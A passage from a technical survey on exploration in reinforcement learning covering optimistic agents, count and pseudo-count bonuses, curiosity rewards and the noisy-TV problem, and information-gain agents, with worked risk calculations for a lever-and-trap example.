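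The proof also limits the number of mistakes, since the agent can fall short only during the steps just before a contradiction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 per cent of the highest possible value, there are at most 46 such steps for each contradicted environment. A list of 1,000 environments therefore allows at most about 46,000 mistakes. Sunehag and Hutter later lowered this limit for environments that share parts, which they call laws. For instance, 20 unknown features, each fixed at 0 or 1, make over a million possible environments but only 40 laws. Each observation that refutes a law eliminates every environment containing it.

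When environments involve chance, an observation may make one unlikely without ruling it out. The agent therefore drops an environment once the probability of the history under it falls below some fraction $z$ of the highest probability under any environment on the list. If the list has $k$ environments, then with probability at least $1 - z(k-1)$ the agent keeps the true one and comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour.

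The theorems don't assume that mistakes are reversible, so they apply to the lever. Suppose the list contains only SURE-TRAP and HEAVEN-LEVER. The optimistic agent pulls the lever on its first step because HEAVEN-LEVER offers the higher value. Unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, it pulls however improbable HEAVEN-LEVER is. But if the list contains only SURE-TRAP and RARE-TRAP, the optimistic agent never pulls, because staying is the best policy in both.

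The optimist's behaviour therefore depends on which favourable environments are on its list. Suppose the true environment is RARE-TRAP and the list also contains 1,000 imaginary environments, one in which heaven opens at the first pull, one in which it opens at the second, and so on up to the thousandth. After each disappointment, the most favourable remaining environment is the one where the next pull succeeds. The agent pulls up to 1,000 times, which gives it a 63 per cent chance of ending in the trap, and if it survives it never pulls again. If the list contained infinitely many such environments, one for each pull, the agent would never choose to stop pulling. The proof of the Try Everything lemma relies on these environments, and the class of all computable environments contains all of them.

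An agent that is optimistic over a finite list of environments thus eventually stops exploring, but a guarantee over all computable environments requires it to keep exploring. Sunehag and Hutter also treat infinite lists by having the agent add new environments over time, and their bound on its mistakes then depends on how fast it adds them. Lattimore and Hutter had already combined the two ideas in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, whose weakly asymptotically optimal agent resembles AIXI with an added exploration component similar to UCB.

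Optimism can also stop AIXI from settling too early. Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that starts at the first of six positions in a row, where it receives 0. It must cross four positions that each give $-1$ to reach the last, which gives $+1$ per step in one possible environment and $-1$ in another. A Bayesian agent that discounts moderately and gives both environments similar weight stays where it is, even if $+1$ is the true reward. If the designer adds a third possible environment in which the last position gives an enormous reward, the agent expects enough reward to make the crossing. More generally, Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI becomes optimal if its prior gives the true environment some weight and if, from some time on, the value it expects never falls below the true optimum.

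An *optimistic AIXI* achieves this more easily because it has several priors and at each step uses the one that gives the highest expected reward. It accepts any bet with a positive expected payoff under at least one of its priors, while a pessimistic agent requires a positive expected payoff under all of them. Sunehag and Hutter briefly consider combining the two, so that the agent first rules out every action that leads to disaster in some environment on its list and then chooses optimistically among the rest. Faced with the lever, such an agent would stay. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, it would have to rule out both actions, so the combination would not help.

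### From counts to pseudo-counts

MBIE-EB relies on visit counts, which are of little use when the same screen rarely recurs. According to Bellemare and colleagues, this is why count-based methods had played no role in the successes of deep reinforcement learning by 2016, when most practical systems still used simple rules such as ε-greedy.

Their solution was the *pseudo-count*, an estimate of how often a state has in effect been visited. It comes from a density model, which learns from the screens so far and assigns a probability to any screen $x$. Let $\rho$ be the probability of $x$ before the model learns from one more occurrence of $x$, and $\rho'$ the probability immediately afterwards. If the model simply counted, it would have seen $x$ on $\hat N$ of $\hat n$ occasions, and one more occurrence would add 1 to both numbers:

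$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

Bellemare and colleagues require these equations to hold for any density model and treat $\hat N$ and $\hat n$ as unknowns. The first equation gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$. Putting this into the second gives $\rho'(\hat N/\rho + 1) = \hat N + 1$, and solving for $\hat N$ yields

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

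The pseudo-count is therefore large when another look at the screen barely changes the model. If the probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. If it jumps from 0.001 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 0.1. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, the familiar screen would earn the agent 0.1 and the unfamiliar one 3.2. Bellemare and colleagues actually used

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}},$$

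which can never exceed 0.5.

They tested the idea on *Freeway*, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. An agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up the screen for 250,000 frames, so it reached the far side only in some periods, with the cars in different places each time. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the true count. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, as the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts.

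A pseudo-count measures how unfamiliar a picture is to one model. The model in these experiments used 42-by-42-pixel images in eight shades of grey and predicted each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left. A change of a few pixels that meant death in the game might barely alter the pseudo-count, while a harmless change of scenery could earn the agent a large bonus.

### Results on Atari games

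*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test. Its first level has 24 hazardous rooms, and to leave the first room the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and return to open a door. Rewards are so rare that most published agents scored close to zero. After 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' agent had visited 15 rooms with the bonus and 2 without it. With the bonus, its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than any earlier published result.

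Part of this success came from how the agent learned rather than from the bonus. The agent mixed its usual step-by-step updates with the total reward it had collected by the end of each episode, so a distant bonus affected the values of earlier states much sooner. Without this mixing, the agent still explored far more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, also found that the mixed update greatly helped exploration where rewards were very rare. They replaced the simple density model with a neural network, PixelCNN, and achieved a higher maximum score than the earlier version on 52 of 57 Atari games. To make the network's pseudo-counts grow at roughly the right rate, they had to scale down its learning signal on a fixed schedule during training, so the bonus faded partly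 because of that schedule.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how far the gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* carried over to other games. Earlier comparisons had used different learners and lengths of training, so the team trained every method with the same learner, Rainbow, for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where all of them clearly beat ε-greedy and pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points. On the five other games that the field considered hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on *Gravitar* ε-greedy was well ahead. On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on every game except *Seaquest*.

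Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the earlier progress on hard games came from better learners, so success on a single famous game is not good evidence that bonuses work in general. The results on easy games are at least as informative about danger, because they show that a bonus can distort an agent's choices enough to reduce the reward it earns.

Two of Bellemare and colleagues' results bear more directly on danger. The first is from *Pitfall!*, where the player loses points by running into certain hazards. They added the bonus to A3C, which trains several copies of an agent in parallel. After 200 million frames, the average score was about $-156$ with the bonus and $-9$ without it. The agent with the bonus probably moved around more and so met more hazards, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

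The second concerns whether losing a life ends the episode. Some experimenters set it up that way, so the agent learns to expect no further reward after losing one life. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, A3C with the bonus averaged 1,127 points when losing a life did not end the episode and 143 when it did. Bellemare and colleagues call the observation anecdotal. It fits the view that the bonus works best when dying loses the agent little future reward, since an agent that expects to lose all later reward and bonuses has more reason to avoid hazardous rooms.

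Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) improved the counting in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, which does not need a density model. Every time the agent visits a state, their program flips a set of fair coins, records each as $+1$ or $-1$, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. Because the flips are random, the network minimizes its error by outputting each coin's average over all visits to that state. After one visit the average is $+1$ or $-1$, and its square is 1. After $n$ visits the positive and negative results partly cancel, and the expected square is exactly $1/n$. Averaging the network's squared outputs over the coins and taking the square root therefore gives an estimate of $1/\sqrt n$, the bonus that MBIE-EB uses. Lobel and colleagues also add a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a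 pseudo-count of about 1.

Lobel and colleagues tested the coin-flip bonus in a simulated grid where they knew the true counts, and it closely matched the correct bonuses. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to states the agent had visited once and states it had visited 25 times, although the bonus after 25 visits should have been a fifth as large. In nine simulated tasks with a robot arm, the coin-flip bonus did better than random network distillation, a popular bonus based on prediction error, in six and equally well in one. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, all the exploration methods performed about equally well, but when Lobel and colleagues made the game more random, the coin-flip bonus did better than random network distillation. They acknowledged in 2023, however, that count-based exploration was not the dominant approach in practice.

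### The price of a pull

Accurate counts make it possible to calculate how much danger a bonus will lead an agent to accept. Suppose an agent in RARE-TRAP looks only one step ahead and compares the average reward of each action, plus a bonus for the lever. Staying is familiar and earns no bonus. As long as the agent escapes the trap, each pull gives 0.4, so the agent keeps pulling while

$$0.4 + \frac{c}{\sqrt N} > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, while}\quad N < \left(\frac{c}{0.1}\right)^2.$$

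For $c = 1$, the bonus stops paying after 100 pulls. Doubling $c$ quadruples the number of pulls.

| Bonus for a pull | Number of pulls | Chance of ending in the trap |
|---|---|---|
| $1/N$ | 10 | 1% |
| $1/\sqrt N$ | 100 | 10% |
| $2/\sqrt N$ | 400 | 33% |
| $\sqrt{2\ln t/N}$ (UCB), by step one million | about 2,760 | 94% |

The $1/N$ bonus is by far the safest here, but Kolter and Ng proved it insufficient for near-optimal behaviour. R-max has no bonus weight, and its risk depends on the threshold $m$. If $m$ is 500, the agent must pull the lever 500 times before it estimates that pulling is worth less than staying, and it has a 39 per cent chance of not completing those pulls.

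Unlike the other rules, UCB increases the bonus for pulling the lever whenever the agent doesn't pull it. The number of pulls is roughly $200 \ln t$, which grows without limit, so the agent is certain to end up in the trap. UCB also gives staying a small bonus, which lowers the figures at step one million to about 2,500 pulls and 92 per cent. Over a billion steps, a UCB agent would pull about 4,100 times if it survived, compared with about 21 times for an agent that explores with probability $1/t$.

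Knowing about the trap only slightly reduces the number of pulls in RARE-TRAP. An agent that plans ahead and knows the exact odds gives up 0.1 in immediate reward with each pull and risks everything it would get by staying, which is worth 5 before normalization. The risk adds $0.9 \times 0.001 \times 5 = 0.0045$ to the expected loss from each pull. With $c = 1$, and assuming that the trap offers no bonus, this agent pulls 92 times, compared with 100 for an agent that doesn't know about the trap.

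In SURE-TRAP, foresight makes a larger difference. An agent that values the untried lever at 1 pulls at once. Now consider a planner that correctly predicts the trap, perhaps because it has seen a similar one, but has never been inside. The states there are unfamiliar, so it expects a bonus of $c/\sqrt n$ on its $n$th step in the trap, counting the pull as the first. The discounted total is

$$c\left(1 + \frac{0.9}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{0.9^2}{\sqrt 3} + \dots\right) \approx 4.47\,c.$$

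Staying is worth 5, so the planner pulls only if $c$ exceeds about 1.12. A more farsighted planner needs a larger $c$, because the bonus fades while the lost reward continues. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 3.05.

The threshold is also proportional to the reward for staying. If that reward were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a weight of 0.112 would be enough, and if it were zero, any positive weight would be enough, unless the agent expected to find more novelty elsewhere. Designers add exploration bonuses mostly to tasks like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the task reward is nearly always zero, so a small $c$ offers little protection there.

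If a bonus fades with the number of visits, the agent accepts a risk when the bonus outweighs the loss it predicts, so a designer can lower $c$ until the agent avoids a known danger. This does not protect the agent from a danger it does not predict, as in the first calculation for RARE-TRAP. UCB's growing bonus eventually outweighs any fixed loss. Even if an agent had one pull on record and knew that the next would lose it the full 5 units, the UCB bonus for pulling would exceed that loss after about 268,000 steps. Forced exploration involves no such comparison, because an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying the lever however large a loss it predicts.

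## Rewards for prediction error and the noisy-TV problem

A count-based bonus shrinks with every visit to a state, even if the agent has learned nothing there. A *curiosity* reward is larger the worse the agent predicted what it then observed, so it shrinks only when the predictions improve. That may take a few visits or millions, and in some states it never happens.

### From Schmidhuber to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

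Schmidhuber proposed such a reward in 1991. His agent trains a *world model*, a network that takes in the current state and the chosen action and predicts the next state. In the notation of Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, the reward is the distance between the prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$ and the state that actually follows:

$$r_t = \|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|$$

The model trains on every transition the agent experiences. Its errors therefore shrink wherever the agent has spent time, and the agent has to go elsewhere to earn more reward. In a second paper from the same year, Schmidhuber rewarded the agent for the model's *improvement*, measured as the model's error on a transition before a training step minus its error on that transition afterwards.

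The first reward is the basis of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues published in 2017. It doesn't predict images pixel by pixel. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found that curiosity about raw pixels worked badly in every environment they tried, probably because small, irrelevant details dominate the error. ICM predicts *features* instead, using three networks:

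1. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation $x$ into a short list of numbers, its features.
2. An inverse model takes in the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training it also trains the encoder.
3. A forward model $f$ takes in the current observation and the action, and predicts the features of the next observation.

The reward is the squared error of the forward model, $\|f(x_t,a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\|^2$. The inverse model only shapes the features. Training the encoder to reveal the agent's actions makes it keep whatever the agent can affect, but does not require it to keep anything else. Burda and colleagues note that such features may omit something important that the agent cannot immediately influence.

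They compared this encoder with three alternatives on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, then compared only the random and inverse-dynamics features on 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that an episode had ended.

| Features | Source | Result on Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | Poor throughout |
| Random | A network with fixed random weights | More points than random play in 70% of the 48 games |
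| Variational autoencoder | A network that learns to compress images | No better than random or inverse-dynamics features, and somewhat unstable |
| Inverse dynamics | The ICM encoder | More points than random play in 75% of the 48 games |

Surprisingly, an untrained network does almost as well as a trained one. Burda and colleagues attribute this to stability, since fixed features give the forward model a fixed target. They also suggest that curious agents score points because game designers place rewards where players find something new. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent scored lower than random play.

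### Random network distillation

A partly overlapping team, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent has to predict. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that take in an observation $x$ and output a list of numbers. The *target* network $f$ has random weights that never change. The *predictor* $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the bonus is its remaining error:

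$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

The target assigns every observation a fixed, arbitrary label, and the predictor gets the label right only for observations like those it has trained on. The error therefore measures how unfamiliar an observation is. RND is closer in this respect to a pseudo-count than to ICM, because its prediction doesn't involve an action or a next state.

To check that the error tracks novelty, the team trained predictors on images of handwritten digits. Most of the images were zeros, which stood for familiar states, and a varying number showed another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. The experiment also answered the objection that a perfect training method could find a predictor that copies the target on every possible input, including those the agent has never seen, which would make the bonus vanish everywhere.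 Ordinary gradient-based training did not generalize that far.

RND needs to scale both its inputs and its bonus. The target network cannot adapt to its inputs, so its output may barely vary from one image to the next unless the designer first normalizes each pixel by its running mean and spread. Raw prediction errors also differ widely between games, so RND divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much its discounted sum varies.

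On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed the level. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent had found 15 rooms, but it used only 50 million frames, while most RND runs used 1.97 billion.

### Why the reward for a coin never fades

Curiosity rewards treat an error as a sign that there is something left to learn. Suppose that an observation is the result of a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, and that the model predicts a number $p$. The expected squared error is

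$$\tfrac12(1-p)^2 + \tfrac12 p^2 = (p-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.25.$$

Training can remove the first term by moving $p$ to ½, but no amount of data reduces the second. An agent that has watched 10,000 flips still earns 0.25 for the next one, while a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ would have fallen to 0.01. In general, the lowest attainable squared error is the variance of the outcome. If the reward is instead the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, it settles at the outcome's entropy, as Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight*.

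Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after the usual example of a television showing static or random channels. The agent gets more reward in front of the screen than anywhere it has learned to predict, so it stays there. Its reward comes from aleatoric uncertainty, although only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to explore.

Prediction error can persist even without true randomness. In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues list a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its task and missing observations as other causes. For example, if a computer program produces each screen from the last by a fixed rule, an agent that sees only the screens may never work out the rule.

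### The maze with a television

The same study tested the problem in a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received no reward until it reached the goal, which gave a reward of 1. An agent without curiosity never found the goal. With a curiosity reward based on either random or inverse-dynamics features, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

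Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. They tested the same two kinds of features, leaving out pixels and autoencoders because those had done worse on games. The television drastically slowed learning with both, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

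Burda and colleagues built the maze because they had not noticed the effect in their games. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a natural case in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The banks reappear in random places whenever the car enters another maze. The car can also drop dynamite, which explodes at a moment that is hard to predict. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity entered and left mazes endlessly while dropping dynamite.

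This behaviour happened to score well because banks sometimes reappeared right under the car. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured how much of the maze the car crossed per episode and found that coverage fell sharply just as the score rose. A high game score therefore doesn't show that an agent is exploring.

### Why a remote control defeats inverse-dynamics features

ICM has some built-in protection against the noisy-TV problem. If a television flickers regardless of what the agent does, the picture contains no information about the agent's last action, so the encoder can leave it out and the forward model doesn't have to predict it.

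The agent loses this protection if it has a remote control. The inverse model can then infer from a change of channel that the agent pressed the button. Since the encoder processes each observation separately, its features must describe the picture well enough for the inverse model to detect the change. The next picture is random, so the forward model cannot predict its features.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed this in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* by adding an action that replaced the next game frame with a random photograph. Without this action, ICM did better than curiosity about pixels, but it failed when the action was available. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three grid-world tasks that require an agent to cross rooms, find keys or move obstacles. With action-triggered noise, the number of episodes ICM completed fell to almost zero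 on all three.

### What RND's fixed target solves

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) traces prediction errors to four causes: too little data, randomness in the quantity to be predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND removes the second and third because the target network always gives the same output for the same image and the predictor can have the same structure as the target.

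This works for the coin because an RND agent sees only two pictures, heads and tails, and its predictor soon learns both labels. The agent never has to predict the order in which they appear. But a screen of 200 pixels, each randomly black or white, can show about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ pictures. Each picture is new, so the bonus falls only as far as the predictor can generalize from old static to new static. Mavor-Parker and colleagues reached the same conclusion after random photographs also trapped their RND agent.

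In Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 experiment, RND's resistance to noise depended on whether the noise was part of its input. Agents moved about a 30-by-30 grid where every cell displayed 200 black or white pixels. In one half, each cell always showed the same picture. In the other half, every visit produced a new random one. One RND agent received its grid position as input. It spread its time fairly evenly and spent 53 per cent of the last 5,000 steps in the predictable half. Another received the pixels and ended up almost entirely in the random half.

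RND was also vulnerable in other tests, to varying degrees. Jarrett and colleagues found that RND explored a whole maze despite randomly moving obstacles. It did worse when random pixels covered a quarter of its observations, and much worse when it could trigger them itself. In Joseph and colleagues' grid worlds, RND failed as completely as ICM, but it kept most of its coverage in a simulated puzzle with nine buttons, where the noise had less effect on most methods.

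*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares RND with an agent that trains only to reach a given goal. Adding a noisy television lowered RND's success rate by about 11 per cent and the other agent's by about 8 per cent, although RND spent two to four times as long in the room with the television. RND visited 91 per cent of all states, and the other agent visited 36 per cent. But this count treated the same position with a different television picture as a different state, so an agent could raise its coverage by watching the television.

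### Subtracting the predictable amount of error

Mavor-Parker and colleagues let the world model estimate its own noise. Their *aleatoric mapping agent* has a network with two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ that says how far off the prediction is likely to be. If $e$ is the actual error, training minimizes

$$\frac{e^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2,$$

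and the agent's reward is $e^2 - \eta\hat\sigma^2$. Claiming a large variance makes the first term small but increases the second. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise for the coin is $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.25$, its true variance. With $\eta = 1$, the reward for another flip is then $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the team set $\eta$ to 2, which would turn a coin flip into a penalty of 0.25.

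They tested the method in grid worlds with four and six rooms, where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced the number of states that an agent with ordinary curiosity visited, but hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent. In *Bank Heist*, their agent covered more of the maze than ICM but scored fewer points.

The weakness is that the network has to estimate the noise from prediction errors that are partly due to its own ignorance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it will separate the two cleanly. They also acknowledge that variance estimates can be unreliable for inputs unlike the training data, which are the inputs a curious agent seeks out.

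Bhaskara and Wang use a separate network, the *critic*, to estimate the error that will remain after training. The critic trains on the world model's error just after each update, and the agent's reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. In the random half of their grid, the correct estimate is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$, which is the coin calculation repeated for 200 pixels. The critic came within 5 per cent of this value after 400 of the 35,000 steps. It can learn this quickly because it only has to estimate how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell will show.

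The agents' final world models differed greatly in their average error on the predictable half of the grid:

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| RND with the position as input | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| One-step improvement (Schmidhuber's second reward) | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND with the pixels as input | 6.84 |
| Prediction error (Schmidhuber's first reward) | 7.11 |

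The prediction-error agent stopped visiting the predictable half within the first few thousand steps and learned less about it than an agent moving at random. Random movement has an advantage in this grid because there are no walls and the agent starts at the border between the halves. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their critic in a larger environment.

### Hindsight representations

Jarrett and colleagues start from a game of dice. A player bets on a six and loses. She couldn't have predicted this, but afterwards she can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, and any of those numbers loses. If she knows the rules, the result makes complete sense in hindsight, and another bet would teach her nothing.

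Their method adds a network that takes the whole transition, including the outcome, as input and produces a *hindsight vector* $z$. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the previous state, the action and $z$. For the coin, $z$ can record heads or tails, so the reconstruction becomes perfect and the reward falls to zero.

Without a further condition, $z$ could copy the entire outcome, and the agent would earn no reward, even for things it could still learn. Jarrett and colleagues therefore add a second term that penalizes $z$ for carrying information about the previous state and action, so that $z$ should contain only the unpredictable part of the outcome. They prove that the combined reward vanishes once training reaches its optimum, if the networks can represent the true environment.

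They added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that had reached superhuman scores on difficult Atari games. In a maze where doing nothing produced random pixels, the original method kept doing nothing, while the version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the only noise came from *sticky actions*, a standard device that sometimes makes the game repeat the agent's previous action. With stickiness set to just 0.1 and curiosity as the only reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, but with hindsight it found most of the rooms. Slightly unreliable controls can therefore be enough to cause the noisy-TV problem, even without a visible source of noise.

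Some of this evidence is weak. The test on the ten hardest Atari games used one run per method. On *Bank Heist*, Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by the game score, and their agent scored far higher with hindsight than without it. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that the agent caught by noise scored higher, and had warned against using the score to measure exploration.

### Learning-progress monitoring

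In principle, Schmidhuber's second reward doesn't draw the agent to the coin, since a model that already predicts ½ can't improve. In practice, a single training step changes the error only slightly and noisily, which may explain why the reward did worse than random moves in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. The RND team considered improvement-based methods hard to scale.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, revived the idea as *learning-progress monitoring*. They update the world model at intervals and train a second network to predict how large the previous version's error would have been. The reward is

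$$\text{expected log error of the previous model} - \text{log error of the current model}.$$

If an update reduces the squared error on a transition from 0.25 to 0.10, the agent receives a reward of $\ln(0.25/0.10) \approx 0.92$. For the coin, both terms are $\ln 0.25$, so the agent receives no reward. Averaging over the previous model's errors makes the signal steadier than comparing two individual errors.

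On pairs of digit images, some predictable and some random, the new reward dropped to zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's reward took about 400 steps, and until then it was higher for the random pairs. Hou and colleagues also tested several methods on a car that has to build up momentum in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers in place of its position and speed. The car's possible positions and speeds were divided into 100 cells, and the table gives the percentage of cells each agent visited.

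| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 77 | 67 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91 | 61 |
| RND | 46 | 28 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33 | 13 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 91 | 13 |

Learning-progress monitoring lost the least coverage, but it was not the best method without noise. In the noisy version, its lead over the disagreement method was smaller than the variation between its five runs. The aleatoric mapping agent lost 60 per cent of its coverage here, although noise had hardly affected it in its developers' experiments. Each of these remedies has done best in tests that its own developers designed, so their ranking is uncertain. The finding that noise severely reduces the coverage of plain prediction-error curiosity is better established, because five separate teams have reproduced it in different environments.

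### Too little exploration

Papers on curiosity often call a source of noise a "stochastic trap". The agent can leave this trap at any time, unlike the one behind the lever, and only its own reward keeps it there. A noisy television can therefore hold an agent even in an ergodic environment.

An asymptotically optimal agent would have to leave the television, because the Try Everything lemma requires it to carry out every plan infinitely often, including walking to the far end of the maze. An agent that stays in front of the television sees something new at every step, but it keeps repeating the same plan, so it explores less than the lemma requires.

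The remedies restore coverage without turning curiosity into forced exploration, because the curiosity reward falls to zero once the world model is as accurate as it can become. From then on, only the task reward guides the agent. Jarrett and colleagues saw an RND agent stop exploring a small maze for this reason. Such an agent would fail to discover an environment that behaves normally a million times and then turns into heaven.

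Whether noise protects the agent from danger depends on where the noise is. Suppose an agent in RARE-TRAP looks one step ahead, expects a task reward of 0.4 for a pull, and earns a curiosity reward with bonus weight $c = 1$. After $N$ harmless pulls, it predicts that a pull leads into the trap with probability $1/(N+2)$, which starts at ½. If the next pull is also harmless, the squared prediction error is $1/(N+2)^2$. Suppose the agent also sees the result of a coin flip, either after each pull or after each step of staying.

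| Coin | Value of a pull | Value of staying | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4 + 1/(N+2)^2$ | 0.5 | Pulls twice, then stays |
| Flips at each pull | $0.65 + 1/(N+2)^2$ | 0.5 | Pulls until it falls into the trap |
| Flips while staying | $0.4 + 1/(N+2)^2$ | 0.75 | Never pulls |

Without a coin, curiosity is much safer than the count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt N$, which led to 100 pulls. The model quickly learns to predict no harm, and the trap's randomness adds only about 0.001 to the average error. With a coin at the lever and any $c$ above 0.4, the agent behaves like the UCB agent and is certain to end up in the trap, after 1,000 pulls on average.

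With the coin on the other side, the agent never touches the lever, whatever the value of $c$. This keeps it out of the trap in RARE-TRAP, but its experience would be the same in HEAVEN-LEVER, where it would miss a reward of 1 forever.

The noise may also be inside the trap. If a coin flips there at every step, a planner that correctly predicts the trap values it at $0.25c$, compared with 0.5 for staying, and enters when $c$ exceeds 2. A screen of 200 random pixels, with their squared errors summed, would lower this threshold to 0.01, which is one reason the scaling of curiosity rewards matters. The threshold is the same at every discount factor, unlike the one for the fading count-based bonus, because the noise produces a bonus for as long as staying would have produced the safe reward.

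## Rewards for information gained

A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for any outcome it failed to predict, even if it learned nothing from that outcome. An alternative is to reward the agent for how much each observation changes its beliefs. BayesExp and Inq use this quantity, information gain, to decide when to explore. Deep learners can add it to the task reward as an exploration bonus.

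### Learning the odds of a coin

An agent has to choose an action before it sees the outcome, so it needs the *expected* information gain. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a difference between two entropies:

$$\text{expected gain} = H[\text{average prediction}] - \text{average of } H[\text{each model's prediction}]$$

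Entropy, $H$, measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The averages are over all the world-models the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. The second term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the true model, so subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the agent considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. It then predicts heads with probability ½, which gives the toss an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy of a toss with a known probability of heads, averaged over all possible probabilities, is 0.72 bits. The agent therefore expects to gain 0.28 bits from the first toss. If half of all tosses come up heads, its expectations for the next toss change as follows.

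| Tosses seen | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.0070 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 0.25 |

The gain falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, faster than a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt n$. The total gain still grows without limit, but only by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. An agent that considers only two possibilities, a fair coin and a two-headed one, can gain at most 1 bit in total. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, both entropies are 1 bit, so it gains nothing even from the first toss.

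### The knowledge-seeking agent

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines a universal agent that ignores task reward and aims only to gain information.

Orseau's earlier agent sought entropy instead, so it valued a plan more highly the more surprising it expected the observations to be. Leike notes that the two goals coincide in deterministic environments, where all surprise comes from ignorance. In a random environment, the entropy-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 bit from every toss of a coin it knows to be fair. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Orseau said that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

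The later agent values a plan at

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\xi),$$

where $w(\nu)$ is its belief in environment $\nu$, and $\xi$ is its overall prediction, averaged over all environments. The KL divergence compares the observations that $\nu$ predicts under the plan with those that $\xi$ predicts. If every environment on the agent's list contains the same fair coin, they all agree with $\xi$ about the coin, and every divergence is 0. Known noise is therefore worthless to this agent. Orseau and colleagues also show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

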